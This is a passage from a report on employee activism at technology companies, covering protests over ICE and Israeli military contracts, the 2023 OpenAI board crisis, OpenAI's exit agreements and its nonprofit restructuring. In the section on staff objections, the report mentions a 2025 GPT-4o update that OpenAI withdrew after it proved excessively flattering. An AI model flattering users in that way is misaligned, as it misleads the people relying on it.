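| Salesforce, June 2018 | Reconsider its contract with CBP | More than 650 | Marc Benioff, the chief executive, said the software played no part in separating families; the company set up an ethics office | Continued |
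| Google, August 2019 | Promise not to bid for a CBP cloud contract or to support ICE | About 1,500 | No public promise | CBP was using Google's cloud by 2020 |
| Palantir, 2019 | Address concerns about its work for ICE; a separate petition asked it to give the profits to charity | More than 200; about 60 | Alex Karp, the chief executive, defended the work | Palantir renewed the contract in August 2019 |

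Microsoft had provoked its employees with a January 2018 blog post that advertised its work for ICE and mentioned using AI to speed up face recognition. After the protest, it said it was not supplying ICE with face recognition. That may have reassured some of the signers, but it left Microsoft defending an ordinary office contract. Such a contract is easier to defend because ICE would replace an email supplier that withdrew, and the withdrawal would not reunite any families.

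Google employees petitioned the company while CBP was still looking for a cloud supplier, before there was a contract to cancel. They wanted a public commitment not to help the immigration agencies "until they stop engaging in human rights abuses". The petition had 70 signatures when Fortune (2019) reported on it, and hundreds more people signed within hours, according to The Verge. The request should have been easier to grant than the one Microsoft received, since a company breaks no promise by not bidding. But in 2020 The Intercept reported that CBP had bought Google's cloud services through a reseller, for use with surveillance towers on the border. A promise not to bid would have needed to cover resellers too, and the employees had asked Google not to help "directly or indirectly".

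Palantir had built the case management system that ICE agents used to assemble information about the people they were investigating, so it could not plausibly describe its product as office software. Karp argued, as Smith had about military work, that elected officials should decide the policy. He could also expect less opposition from his staff than other chief executives, because Palantir had worked for security agencies from the start.

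Chef, a smaller company that made software for managing servers, did give way. It said in September 2019 that it would let its ICE and CBP contracts expire, shortly after a former employee deleted code that Chef's customers relied on and disrupted their systems. The contracts were small and had nothing to do with AI. Few employees of a large company could cause that much disruption alone.

### After the Minneapolis killings

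On 7 January 2026 an ICE agent shot dead Renée Good, an American citizen, in Minneapolis. On 24 January federal agents in the city killed Alex Pretti, a nurse. According to LeadDev (2026), the first killing prompted a new campaign by technology workers, and the second gave it much of its momentum.

Its organisers, ICEout.tech, asked chief executives to call the White House and demand that ICE leave American cities, to cancel their companies' contracts with ICE and to speak out against its violence. The first request was new, and it drew on a recent precedent. When Trump threatened to send the National Guard to San Francisco in October 2025, technology executives called the White House and he backed down, so the organisers asked them to "pick up the phone again" (letter reproduced in Santa Cruz Works' *ICEout.tech*). This request relied on the executives' influence over the president, which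 may matter more than any single contract.

Axios' *Tech workers urge CEOs to condemn ICE* (2026) reported that more than 450 people from companies including Google, Salesforce, Meta, OpenAI and Amazon had signed the letter by 26 January, but that most chief executives stayed silent. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic cautiously criticised ICE (People of Color in Tech, 2026). By 6 February the letter had more than 1,700 signatures.

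That day Google employees published their own petition, with more than 900 names, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Employees Call on Company to End ICE, CBP Contracts* (2026). About 30% of the signers worked in Google Cloud, the division that sells to the agencies. They wanted Google to disclose its immigration and military contracts, answer questions about them at a live staff meeting, limit how agencies could use its products, and end its work with ICE and CBP, according to ThePrint's *More than 900 employees call on Google to end ICE, CBP contracts* (2026) and HRD's *More than 1,000 Google workers raise alarm over company's links to ICE*.

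Google declined to comment on the petition. It had earlier said that some of its work for the Department of Homeland Security, which includes both agencies, was basic cloud infrastructure that many customers can buy. The number of signers passed 1,200 the following week, when employees also accused managers of removing internal posts critical of ICE, according to *Google is censoring anti-ICE speech in the workplace*. The signers made up about one in 160 of Alphabet's employees, compared with one in 20 for the Maven petition. Google announced no change to its contracts. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, first tried to get Google to end its immigration work, but soon turned to the company's negotiations with the Pentagon.

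Palantir employees filled an internal discussion thread with demands for information about the company's work for ICE. Staff had been free to criticise management for years, but in 2026 they doubted that their criticism had any effect. "It's more a question of what it would do, if anything," one told WIRED in *Palantir Employees Are Starting to Wonder if They're the Bad Guys*. Executives defended the contracts. New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, asked the board for an independent human rights assessment in *Letter to Palantir Technologies Requesting Third-Party Human Rights Risk Assessment*.

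Management argues that a supplier can protect people's rights only while it stays involved. Palantir (2026) told the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that its human rights policy centred on "the need to engage" and that confidentiality limited what it could disclose about government customers. The argument for staying involved has some force, because a well-designed system can record every search and restrict who sees what, and a replacement might do neither.

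Such controls work only if the customer applies them properly. Palantir built ICE an app called ELITE for finding people to arrest. In September 2026, Loftus reported in *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* that ICE had given new recruits access to restricted information in the app before they had passed background checks. The government had also never published the privacy assessment that the law requires. ICE was responsible for both failures, but Palantir says its involvement helps prevent this kind of misuse.

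Killings by officers in Minneapolis caused public outrage in both May 2020 and January 2026, and both times technology workers asked their employers to stop helping the agencies involved. Amazon made a concession 16 days after Floyd's death in 2020, but in 2026 Google and Palantir made none over their contracts.

This time the customer was the federal government, which could do far more to punish a company like Amazon than a sheriff's office could, because it buys cloud services on an enormous scale and decides how to regulate AI. Axios noted that many executives had also welcomed Trump's support for the industry. In 2020 Amazon could say it was waiting for Congress, but in 2026 the president's party controlled Congress and no restrictive law was in prospect. Employees also faced a worse job market. In the article ThePrint carried, Bloomberg's reporters blamed it for the more muted protests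 of Trump's second term.

The clearest concession that winter came from Capgemini, a French consultancy. After French politicians and unions objected, it said on 1 February that it would sell the American subsidiary that had a contract to help ICE locate people. A sale would end Capgemini's involvement, but the subsidiary could carry on under a new owner.

Karp eventually agreed with some of the criticism, telling Politico in November 2026 that the deportation crackdown had gone too far, according to Raw Story's *CEO who powered ICE's technology now says Trump's deportations went too far* (2026). Trump had already admitted this, so Karp could say it without contradicting his customer.

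## 2023 to 2025: Employees change decisions at OpenAI, but not always towards caution

Only small minorities of employees signed the petitions against military, police and immigration contracts. In November 2023, 97% of OpenAI's employees signed a letter threatening to quit. Their main demand was the return of their chief executive, and the board agreed to it a day later. The employees did not ask for any limits on AI.

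### The five days of November 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most valuable work, benefits everyone. It later created a for-profit company to raise money, but the nonprofit's board kept control. The directors' duty was to the mission, so they could in principle stop a profitable project or dismiss a chief executive they did not trust. Tasha McCauley, who joined the board in 2018, testified that she believed the organisation had been "structured to resist pressure from investors", according to Piedmont Exedra. She was a witness in the 2026 trial of a lawsuit in which co-founder Elon Musk accused OpenAI of betraying its nonprofit mission.

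On Friday 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying publicly only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Helen Toner, one of the four, later testified that the reason was a pattern of behaviour involving "his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight", rather than a single cause (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, 2026). Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and another of the four, had considered removing Altman for at least a year and had written a 52-page document of evidence for the board (Reuters, *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*, 2026). Altman denied being dishonest.

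Employees knew almost none of this at the time. The company's president, Greg Brockman, resigned in protest, and several senior researchers followed. McCauley testified that the directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". By Monday morning the board had appointed an outsider as chief executive, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered Altman and Brockman their own new research group.

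The staff letter began circulating that day. By the evening, 747 of the 770 employees had signed it, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The signatories said they would leave for Microsoft unless every director resigned and the board reinstated Altman and Brockman. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for everyone, as quoted in Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023). They also alleged that the directors had called the destruction of OpenAI consistent with its mission, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023). Sutskever also signed, and publicly expressed regret for his part in the dismissal.

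The remaining directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership, but the merger did not happen. Late on Tuesday they agreed to Altman's return. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. Altman did not get his board seat back immediately, and he accepted an investigation by outside lawyers. In March 2024 the lawyers concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal", and he rejoined the board. He was still chief executive in late 2026.

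### Why the threat worked

Two people who changed sides have explained why under oath. Sutskever backed Altman's return after Microsoft offered to hire the staff and most of them threatened to leave. "I felt that, had I not done this, the company would be destroyed," he testified (Hemmadi, 2026, *Sutskever’s concerns about OpenAI collapse led to his turnaround on Altman*). Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, said that Altman had misled her and undermined her role, but that she supported his return because she thought the company might fall apart (Particle, *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*). Both still had complaints about Altman when they testified, so they had little reason to invent a flattering explanation.

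Investors also pressed for Altman's return, but they could not vote the directors out. Microsoft's offer threatened the board only because the staff were willing to accept it. Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella testified that he feared employees would leave en masse and wanted to keep the team from joining Google or Musk, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

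The signers risked much less than employees who threaten to resign usually do. Microsoft was ready to hire them, and other companies, including Salesforce, were trying to recruit them, according to *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* (Jones, 2023). Accepting the board's decision could also have cost them money. Investors led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt, according to *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* (Clark, Holmes and Victor). The buyers planned to spend up to $1 billion, according to *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* (Heeter and Clark). If current employees had been the only sellers, that would have averaged about $1.3 million each. The sale resumed once Altman was back, and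 Bloomberg's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024) reported its completion the following February.

Many employees probably also admired Altman or thought the board had behaved recklessly. Toner later said that some feared retaliation if they did not support him. Only 23 people did not sign, so anyone who refused was conspicuous. The number of signatures is therefore too high as a measure of how many people held a strong opinion about who should run the company, but it gave the board an accurate measure of how many might leave.

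The revolt is the clearest example of employee power at a frontier lab, and the employees used that power to defeat the directors whose job was to restrain the company. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced. Later boards also learned from the revolt that they could lose the company if they dismissed a popular chief executive.

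The employees had a reasonable defence. The directors had made a drastic decision without explaining it to the staff it affected. If the board had held out, most of the researchers might have continued the same work at Microsoft, where no nonprofit board could intervene. By Monday, bringing Altman back may have been the best way to preserve any nonprofit oversight of their work, though partly because the employees were threatening to leave.

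### The exit agreements

Employees who distrusted OpenAI's leaders could still resign, but until May 2024 they risked losing a lot of money if they then criticised the company. OpenAI paid its staff partly in units resembling shares. Employees earned, or "vested", these units over several years and considered the vested ones their property.

Vox journalist Kelsey Piper said in *Reporting on tech with Kelsey Piper* that OpenAI threatened to cancel departing employees' vested equity units unless they signed an exit agreement. The agreement barred them from ever criticising OpenAI or revealing that the agreement existed. Some had only a week to decide, according to Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*. The units could be worth millions of dollars, and in practice holders could sell them only at sales that OpenAI organised.

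Piper had heard rumours of a non-disparagement agreement for years. The proof came from former employees who had kept their dispute with the company in writing. When the personnel department suggested a phone call, they asked for an email instead. They listed the clauses they objected to and offered to sign a version without them. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance, had refused to sign at all, although he expected to lose most of his family's wealth.

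Vox published its first report on 17 May 2024. Altman apologised the next day, saying that he had not known about the threat to cancel equity and that OpenAI had already been revising its exit paperwork for about a month. Vox then published company documents containing a similar provision, signed by Altman and the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. The signatures made Altman's explanation harder to accept, though they do not prove that he had read the clause.

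On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it had never cancelled anyone's vested units and never would. It promised to drop the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and to release people who had already signed, according to NBC Los Angeles. The release did not cover agreements in which both sides had promised not to criticise each other. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the release freed a majority of past employees.

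The publicity almost certainly explains why OpenAI released former staff within a week, even if it had already planned to change its forms. The terms also threatened every current employee's pay, which was dangerous for a company that competes for researchers. Piper thought the story would not have "caught fire" if OpenAI had offered severance pay for silence, as many employers do. The employees won a dispute about their own property, and the public gained because those employees could speak more freely about safety. The exit terms have not returned, but OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 has renewed the argument over how freely its staff can speak.

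### The safety staff leave

In the same month, OpenAI lost the two leaders of its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much more capable than people. Sutskever later founded his own lab. Jan Leike wrote that the company's "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and soon joined Anthropic. In 2023 OpenAI had promised the new team 20% of its computing power over four years, but it did not keep that promise, according to Fortune (2024). The company disbanded the team within days of the two leaders' departure and moved some members to other groups.

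Later that year OpenAI dissolved another team, AGI Readiness, which had examined the risks of AGI and how to reduce them. Campbell, who had worked there, resigned because she could not find similar work elsewhere in the company. William Saunders, another researcher who had left OpenAI, wrote in testimony to a Senate committee in September 2024 that he had "lost faith that by themselves they will make responsible decisions about AGI" (Saunders 2024).

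The resignations attracted attention but did not lead OpenAI to restore either team. The company did set up a Safety and Security Committee in late May, made up largely of its own directors, and announced at the same time that it had begun training its next frontier model, according to VentureBeat. That September it made the group an independent board committee with the power to delay a release. The departures may have hastened this change, but they also left fewer people inside the company to bring problems to the committee.

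On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former lab employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. All four signers still working at OpenAI stayed anonymous. They argued that the public depended on employees for warnings because labs had few obligations to disclose risks, and that ordinary whistleblower protection did not help when a dangerous practice was legal. They asked the labs to:

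- stop using agreements or threats to employees' equity to prevent criticism about risks;
- give employees an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
- let them raise concerns publicly, provided they protected trade secrets;
- refrain from punishing those who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

OpenAI had largely conceded the first request two weeks earlier. It answered the others by pointing to its anonymous hotline and its new committee, but neither sent complaints to an independent body. The last request was the hardest for any company to grant, because employees would in effect decide when the internal channels had failed. The signers tried to limit that risk by accepting that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process if one existed.

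The signers did not ask OpenAI to stop or delay a particular model. They had more success getting politicians' attention. Two Democratic members of Congress questioned Altman about the exit agreements and the employees' concerns (Warren and Trahan, 2024), and California gave some lab employees whistleblower protection in 2025.

### Did staff objections delay any model?

There is no known case from 2023 to 2025 in which objections by OpenAI's staff delayed a model's release. The company tested models before launch, and its Deployment Safety Board reviewed risky releases. But a delay for planned testing is a management decision and does not show that employees forced the delay.

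Most of the known disputes ended with OpenAI releasing the product. GPT-4 reached users in India before the safety board had reviewed it, according to AIChief's *Musk's Lawsuit Puts OpenAI's Safety to the Test*. Murati testified that Altman had been untruthful about whether a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, needed the board's review, and Musk's lawyers alleged that he had released it without one. In May 2024 some employees complained that they had about a week to test GPT-4o for safety, and OpenAI launched it on schedule.

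The best-documented example came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o and made it excessively flattering. Some of its expert testers had said beforehand that the model's behaviour seemed slightly off. Managers released it anyway because the other tests looked good and users in a trial had liked it. They withdrew the update within days, after users complained, and later acknowledged they should have listened to the testers. OpenAI said it would give such warnings more weight in future, so the testers' objection may have changed its procedure.

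Staff may have won an extra safeguard or another week of tests without outsiders hearing of it. But former employees spoke in detail about OpenAI's safety failures in these years, several of them under oath, and they would probably have mentioned any release that staff had stopped.

### The campaign against the for-profit conversion

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed ending the nonprofit's control. Its for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance profit with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit would receive shares and spend the proceeds on charitable work.

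Altman's main argument for a for-profit structure was that OpenAI could not otherwise raise enough money, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Sutskever, who had tried to remove him, agreed about the need for capital. "If there is no funding, there is no big computer," he told the court. OpenAI also had to restructure by the end of 2025 to secure all of a $40 billion investment round led by the Japanese company SoftBank, according to Goldman's *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG* (2025).

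On 11 April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees, most of whom had worked on safety or policy, asked to file a brief in Musk's lawsuit. They accused the company of abandoning the nonprofit mission that had attracted them. One of them, Todor Markov, who had moved to Anthropic, declared that Altman had lied to staff about the exit agreements, according to Fortune (2025). Musk owned a rival lab and stood to benefit if OpenAI struggled, but Markov told Fortune that much of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity and that he could lose heavily if Musk won.

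Twelve days later, nine former employees joined more than 20 other people, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, in a letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Five of the nine had also signed the court brief, so 16 former employees took part in the two efforts. The letter's signers argued that the plan would breach the nonprofit's duty to the public and weaken the attorneys general's power to protect it. OpenAI replied that the nonprofit would become stronger, and that the new company would resemble Anthropic, "where some of these former employees now work". The letter's organisers pointed out that none of the nine worked at Anthropic.

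On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. It said it made the decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the offices of the two attorneys general.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware deserve most of the credit. California's supervises charitable assets in the state, Delaware's oversees nonprofits incorporated there, and OpenAI needed both to approve its plan. Both offices had been examining it since 2024. The former employees had no vote on the conversion and could not block it, and their letter appeared 12 days before the announcement, when OpenAI was already in talks with the regulators.

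The former employees' contribution was probably to explain what the public would lose if the nonprofit gave up control of OpenAI. A coalition of California nonprofits and labour groups had also asked the state to intervene, but it concentrated on getting the nonprofit a fair price for its assets, and a higher payment could have settled that complaint. The former employees argued that no payment could replace control over how OpenAI developed AGI, and they could describe from experience why control mattered. The final plan kept the nonprofit in control, but nobody outside the regulators' offices knows how much the former employees' arguments influenced the result.

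The campaign continued after the concession, and in June two watchdog groups published "The OpenAI Files", a collection of documents and insiders' accounts about the company's leadership and safety culture (Nolan, 2025). In October 2025 the attorneys general allowed the restructuring, on conditions. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them. Its safety committee can stop a release, and the company's directors must consider only the mission on safety questions. In return, OpenAI abolished the limits on investors' profits. The foundation initially held about 26% of the company, a stake worth an estimated $200 billion by the time of Musk's trial.

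The jury rejected Musk's claims in May 2026 because he had sued too late, so it did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Testimony at the trial showed that seven of the foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board, so the directors mostly supervise themselves. The exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee. The directors could legally dismiss Altman, as their predecessors did in 2023, but they would also have to persuade the staff to stay.

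## 2021 to 2026: Protests over cloud and AI contracts with Israel

Employees of Google, Amazon and Microsoft have spent years asking their companies to stop supplying Israel's armed forces. They never had the near-unanimous staff support that brought Altman back to OpenAI. Google and Amazon have kept their contract, but Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli intelligence unit in September 2025. This was perhaps the first time a major American technology company had withdrawn any product from the Israeli army since the war in Gaza began, according to the Institute for Human Rights and Business's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026).

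### The terms of Project Nimbus

In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to build data centres in Israel and provide cloud computing to its public bodies. The customers include the Defence Ministry and Shin Bet, the domestic security service. They can buy AI tools as well as storage.

The two companies gave up most of their power to refuse service. They may not shut down their services in Israel or deny them to particular government bodies, according to *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026). In December 2020 a Google lawyer, Edward du Boulay, warned executives in an email that the company would have to take "a non negotiable contract on terms favourable to the government", and that Israel could change the contract unilaterally (*Documents Contradict Google’s Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel*, The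 Intercept, 2024).

The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025) describes an internal report in which Google's staff also assessed the risks. They expected "very limited visibility" into what Israel did with the software, and noted that Google could not restrict what information the Defence Ministry or Shin Bet moved to the cloud. A team of Israeli employees with security clearances would do some of the work and receive information they could not share with the rest of Google. Under these conditions, the company could hardly carry out human rights due diligence, because it could not see or stop misuse.

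Google's lawyers, policy staff and outside consultants warned that its services could help Israel violate human rights in the West Bank, according to a New York Times story in the Deccan Herald. One consultancy, Business for Social Responsibility, recommended withholding AI from the Israeli military. Google went ahead with the contract, and The Intercept reported that by 2022 it was offering the Defence Ministry its full range of cloud AI tools. The company had estimated that a data centre in Israel could bring in $3.3 billion between 2023 and 2027, partly from banks and other private customers. Israel can extend the contract to as long as 23 years.

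Google publicly describes Nimbus as ordinary cloud computing for government ministries and says it is not aimed at "highly sensitive, classified, or military workloads". Kent Walker, its head of global affairs, told employees in October 2024 that the company's usual terms of service and acceptable use policy applied. But according to an Israeli government summary of the contract, only an "adjusted" version of the suppliers' terms applies. Israel's Finance Ministry refused to show The Intercept the adjusted terms.

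Israel's insistence on these terms was understandable, because a country that moves its ministries to foreign companies' servers becomes vulnerable if those companies change their minds, and Google's staff had shown in 2018 that a protest could end a military contract. When reporters asked a Finance Ministry lawyer whether a supplier could cut off the government, he said the tender requirements ruled it out. Employees who wanted Google to leave Nimbus were therefore asking it to break a contract, not just let one expire as it had with Maven.

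### The letter and the sit-ins

The first public protest came in October 2021, when The Guardian published a letter from anonymous Google and Amazon employees. Nearly 100 people at Google and more than 300 at Amazon had signed it internally, according to Common Dreams (2021). They asked both companies to pull out of Nimbus and cut all ties with the Israeli military. They wrote that they were withholding their names because they feared retaliation (letter reprinted in the Wisconsin Muslim Journal).

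The campaign, called No Tech for Apartheid, drew much more attention after October 2023, when Hamas attacked Israel and Israel went to war in Gaza. Employees pointed out that the Finance Ministry had said in 2021 that the military would use Nimbus, and they worried about what services Google's cloud could offer the military. But they had no documented case of misuse. Time magazine's 2024 report *Google Workers Revolt Over $1.2 Billion Contract With Israel* noted that there was no evidence linking Google's or Amazon's technology to the killing of civilians. Amazon told the magazine it wanted to make its cloud available to all its customers, "wherever they are located".

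On 16 April 2024, employees and supporters occupied parts of Google's offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California, for nearly ten hours, and others protested in Seattle. Some sat in the office of Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud. More than 100 people took part, according to OPB's *Google worker says the company is ‘silencing our voices’* (2024). One organiser said they had already spoken at staff meetings, approached management and handed out leaflets in the offices without effect. Google fired 28 employees (Alba and Love, 2024), and Nimbus was still running more than two years later.

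Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that the company had a duty to be "an objective and trusted provider of information" to users around the world, according to Fortune (2024). Google has users on every side of the conflict, and many would trust its search results less if its employees appeared to be setting its policy on the war. Pichai's argument supports keeping political disputes out of the office, but it is less persuasive as a defence of Nimbus, because selling cloud services to one side's defence ministry is not obviously neutral.

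The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) first wrote to Google and Amazon in late 2024. In April 2026, EFF's *Google and Amazon* (2026) reported that Amazon had ignored its letters and that Google had repeatedly promised a reply without providing one.

Breese credits a later protester, Sofia Liguori, with helping to force Google to reverse its position on gagging former staff. Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind in London, worked on using AI to save energy on the electricity grid. She came to describe such projects as "building the nice face of the devil", because her colleagues talked about the good they were doing and never mentioned Nimbus. Google's reversal on gagging makes it easier for people who leave the company to criticise Nimbus, but it does not change what Google supplies.

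### Microsoft finds no evidence of harm

Microsoft lost the Nimbus tender but kept selling to the Israeli military under its standard commercial terms. In 2024 some Microsoft employees founded No Azure for Apartheid, named after the company's cloud platform, and petitioned Microsoft to end its contracts with the military.

In February 2025 the Associated Press reported that the Israeli military's use of commercial AI products had risen nearly 200-fold after the Hamas attack. Israel was using Azure to transcribe and translate intercepted calls and messages, which it compared with the output of its own AI targeting systems, according to *Microsoft Reduces Israel's Access to Cloud and AI Products*, an AP story published by SecurityWeek. That spring protesters interrupted Microsoft's fiftieth-anniversary event and a speech by Satya Nadella at Build, its annual developer conference.

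Microsoft said it had heard concerns "from our employees and the public" and had reviewed its work with the help of an outside firm. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees and read internal documents. In May 2025 the company announced that it had found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to target or harm people in Gaza, but said it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers (Microsoft, 2025).

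The campaigners still got some disclosure from the statement. It appeared to be the first time Microsoft had publicly acknowledged how deeply it was involved in the war, according to the AP story carried by Fortune. The company confirmed that it sold cloud and AI services to the Defence Ministry and that it had given Israel limited emergency help finding hostages in the weeks after the Hamas attack.

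### The Unit 8200 investigation

On 6 August 2025, The Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian publication +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call published evidence that Unit 8200, Israel's equivalent of the US National Security Agency, had been storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. The campaigners at Google had lacked evidence of this kind.

The arrangement began with a 2021 meeting between Nadella and Unit 8200's commander, Yossi Sariel, according to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*. Microsoft engineers then worked with the unit almost daily to build a separate, customised area within Azure. This let the unit store the calls of almost the whole population, when before it could store only those of tens of thousands of people it considered suspects. Sources said it aimed to store "a million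 calls an hour". By July 2025 Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, or about 200 million hours of audio, though some of it may have belonged to other units.

Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the recordings to plan air strikes in Gaza. Another said officers searched the recordings for a pretext when they wanted to arrest someone in the West Bank but lacked a good enough reason.

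Sariel's interest in mass surveillance began in 2015, when Palestinians unknown to the security services carried out a wave of stabbings. Agencies that watch only known suspects cannot detect such attackers in advance. Several sources told +972 Magazine that the stored calls had saved Israeli lives. The army said it operated within international law to counter terrorism. Microsoft said its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity and it had not known about the surveillance. It also said Nadella had attended only ten minutes of the 2021 meeting.

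Nine days after the investigation appeared, Microsoft announced a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling. Protesters then camped at the company's headquarters in Redmond, and later in August they occupied the office of its president, Brad Smith. Microsoft fired four employees over the protests.

On 25 September Smith told staff Microsoft had "ceased and disabled" certain cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's Defence Ministry. The reviewers had found evidence supporting parts of The Guardian's reporting, including evidence that Israel used storage in the Netherlands. Smith did not name the unit, but sources cited by Davies and Abraham (2025) in *Israel/OPT* said Microsoft had told Israeli officials that Unit 8200 had broken the company's terms of service.

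### Why Microsoft acted

Smith gave the journalists much of the credit. He wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company does not read its customers' files, and that The Guardian had sources with information that Microsoft "could not access". He based the decision on the company's standard terms, which forbid customers to use its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. Hossam Nasr, an organiser of No Azure for Apartheid whom Microsoft had fired, called the decision a "significant and unprecedented win" for the campaign.

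The timing supports Smith's account. More than a year of campaigning had contributed to a review that cleared the company, while the August investigation led to a new review within nine days. Microsoft announced the second review before protesters put up their tents and entered Smith's office, so neither action can have caused it, though they may have made it harder for the company to hide the result.

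IHRB concluded that outside journalism and the legal review triggered Microsoft's decision, not internal criticism and whistleblowing. That distinction is too sharp, because the reporters relied on leaked Microsoft documents and on 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. At least some of the decisive evidence therefore came from inside the company. Nobody has shown publicly whether the sources had any connection with No Azure for Apartheid.

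The campaign probably also made the new evidence more damaging. Pressure from employees and journalists had led Microsoft to declare in May that it had found no misuse, so in August it had to explain why its reviewers had missed what reporters found. In July, 60 shareholders added a little pressure by asking for better checks on customers, but together they held only $80 million of stock in a company worth more than $3 trillion.

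Microsoft also had a legal reason to act. The recordings were in the European Union, where privacy law is strict. Israel's Justice Ministry had warned in 2022 that European courts might order cloud companies to restrict service if they were found to be assisting human rights violations. *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*, an account of the later inquiry in the Israeli business newspaper Globes, reported that Microsoft feared legal and regulatory trouble in Europe. Smith did not mention this risk in his memo.

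The comparison with Google suggests that employee pressure alone was not enough. Google's employees had started three years earlier and had also occupied an executive's office. But they could not point to a specific abuse, the Nimbus data centres were in Israel, and Google had signed away the right to refuse service. Microsoft could cut off Unit 8200 by enforcing its existing terms. An employee campaign is therefore more likely to succeed before a company signs a contract like Nimbus than afterwards.

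Smith's reasoning had also changed since 2018, when he defended military contracts by arguing that elected civilians control the US armed forces. Now he wrote that Microsoft "is not a government or a country" and that, like any company, it decided what to offer its customers. The two positions conflict less than they first appear to, because the Palestinians under surveillance in Gaza and the West Bank cannot vote in Israel's national elections.

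### How much the decision changed

An Israeli security official told the AP that Microsoft's decision would cause "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the army. Officials have a motive to say so, but the claim is plausible because the unit had seven weeks' warning. Within days of the August investigation, it appears to have moved the recordings, as much as 8,000 terabytes, out of the Netherlands, according to a Guardian report quoted in Law in Action's *Big Tech and Military*. GeekWire reported that sources told The Guardian the unit planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud, and that neither Amazon nor the army commented. The unit may therefore have removed most of its data before Microsoft disabled the services.

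Most of Microsoft's business with the Israeli military also continued. Nasr complained that the company had disabled "a small subset of services to only one unit". Microsoft still sold the Defence Ministry software, cloud services and AI translation, and still protected Israel from cyberattacks. Shareholders who want stronger checks count at least 635 active subscriptions with the Israeli military, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026). Microsoft did not answer when the AP asked how it would stop the army from moving the surveillance to another subscription. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and other groups sent Microsoft a letter asking it to suspend any other business that contributed to abuses (Human Rights Watch, *Israel/Palestine*, 2025).

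The consequences inside Microsoft went beyond what it announced in September. In spring 2026, investigators from headquarters travelled to Israel and questioned Alon Haimovich, the head of its Israeli subsidiary. According to Globes, they wanted to know whether local managers had been open with headquarters about what the Defence Ministry was doing. Haimovich left at the end of May. Several managers responsible for governance also left, and Microsoft temporarily put its French subsidiary in charge of the Israeli one.

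Microsoft said only that Haimovich was "stepping down" and praised the subsidiary's growth. No Azure for Apartheid accused the company of trying to cover up its own actions (The National, 2026). Both explanations may be partly right. Local staff may have concealed information, and IHRB argues that the first review cleared Microsoft partly because "those who knew most told the least". But the 2021 meeting with Sariel was at Microsoft's American headquarters, and internal documents show that its leaders regarded Unit 8200 as a valuable customer.

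On 4 June 2026, in the same week that No Azure for Apartheid disrupted that year's Build conference, the company published Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*. Covington's findings had not changed since September, and Microsoft did not restore the services. It promised to:

- review national security contracts more carefully before signing them;
- examine how it manages employees' security clearances in some countries outside the United States;
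- check periodically whether its policies still suit a customer's circumstances, for example after a war begins;
- give employees clearer guidance on acceptable uses;
- let them report concerns anonymously through a new channel called Trusted Technology Review.

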